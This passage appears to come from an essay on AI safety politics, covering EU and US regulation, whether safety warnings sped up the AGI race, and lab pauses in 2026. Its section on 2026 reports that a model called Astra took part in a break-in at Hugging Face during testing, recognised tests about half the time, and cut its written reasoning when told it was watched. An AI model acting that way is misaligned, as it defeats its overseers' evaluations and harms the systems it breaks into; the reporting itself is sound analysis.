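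Work done before ChatGPT had more influence on Europe's law. In June 2020 FLI organised a letter, with over 120 signatures, asking the European Commission to allow for future capabilities when it regulated AI and to resist industry lobbying. The Commission mostly ignored this in its 2021 proposal, which regulated particular uses, such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose systems. FLI records that Tegmark argued the case again before the European Parliament in March 2022. The member states' draft of December 2022, negotiated mostly before ChatGPT came out, covered general-purpose AI. FLI was only one of several groups asking for this, and the strictest duties, for the most powerful models, were added in 2023, when ChatGPT was getting wide attention.

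American law has moved more slowly. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on AI companies to coordinate a slower pace, which suggests they did not expect their own laws to be enough. Wiblin expects a strong federal law to be difficult even with the new Congress, because Trump opposes both slowing AI development and binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

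### Whether the warnings sped up the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Critics of AI safety say much the same thing, though Altman may have been teasing an opponent. *Transformer* repeats a comparison by Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, who said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

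The dates support Altman to different degrees for different companies.

| Company | What the warnings contributed | What they do not explain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Its founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and Tallinn later invested | It came before the decade's letters and popular books, and Hassabis wanted AGI for the sake of science |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Altman and Musk had both recommended *Superintelligence* in the year before they began planning it | Musk's fear of Google was as much about who would control AGI as about accidents |
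| Anthropic, 2021 | Its founders had worked on safety and left OpenAI partly because of it | By then OpenAI and Google were already building large language models |

Warnings about AI helped bring DeepMind an early investor and were a large part of the reason for starting OpenAI. Concern about safety also led people who thought the existing laboratories were not careful enough to start competing ones.

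The usual reply is that other people would have built the same systems, and there is good evidence for this. Google started its Brain laboratory in 2011 and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and both saw the commercial value of deep learning without prompting from books about extinction. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

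But this reply does not answer the accusation, because such systems might have come later even if they would have been built anyway. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 and did not release it to the public. It hurried out a rival to ChatGPT in early 2023, which suggests that OpenAI brought the public race forward by at least some months. Safety researchers also contributed directly, because their 2017 backflip method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

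ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. They can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that already work and skip those that failed. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. This suggests that a company gains about seven months by having someone to follow.

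This figure is a rough estimate for Chinese companies in 2026, which are short of advanced chips, so it is weak evidence of how long Google would have waited without OpenAI. But it weakens the claim that one careful company changes nothing by staying out or slowing down, because followers have less to copy if the leaders slow down. Lifland and colleagues make the same argument for American rules that don't wait for a treaty with China.

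### The pauses and accidents of 2026

The events of 2026 were the first serious test of whether laboratories founded for the sake of safety would slow down when it mattered.

AI companies have taken some voluntary safety measures. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI had also published what its models did to Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that the delay could grow. Anthropic also delayed its next model, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed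 limit’ on AI* (2026). A company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to do any of this voluntarily.

The same events count against them. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an OpenAI test. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. When the testers told Astra that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

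Anthropic warned of self-improving AI while working towards it. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June, says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. The paper proposes a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, modelled loosely on agreements about nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The 14-day rule is some evidence against this view, because Anthropic adopted it without waiting for its competitors, but the delay is short and Anthropic can drop the rule.

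The Centre for the Governance of AI had already proposed a way for laboratories to stop together in its 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause similar work too. They would resume only once they had adequate precautions. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did roughly that on its own in the summer of 2026, but no agreement required its rivals to stop too.
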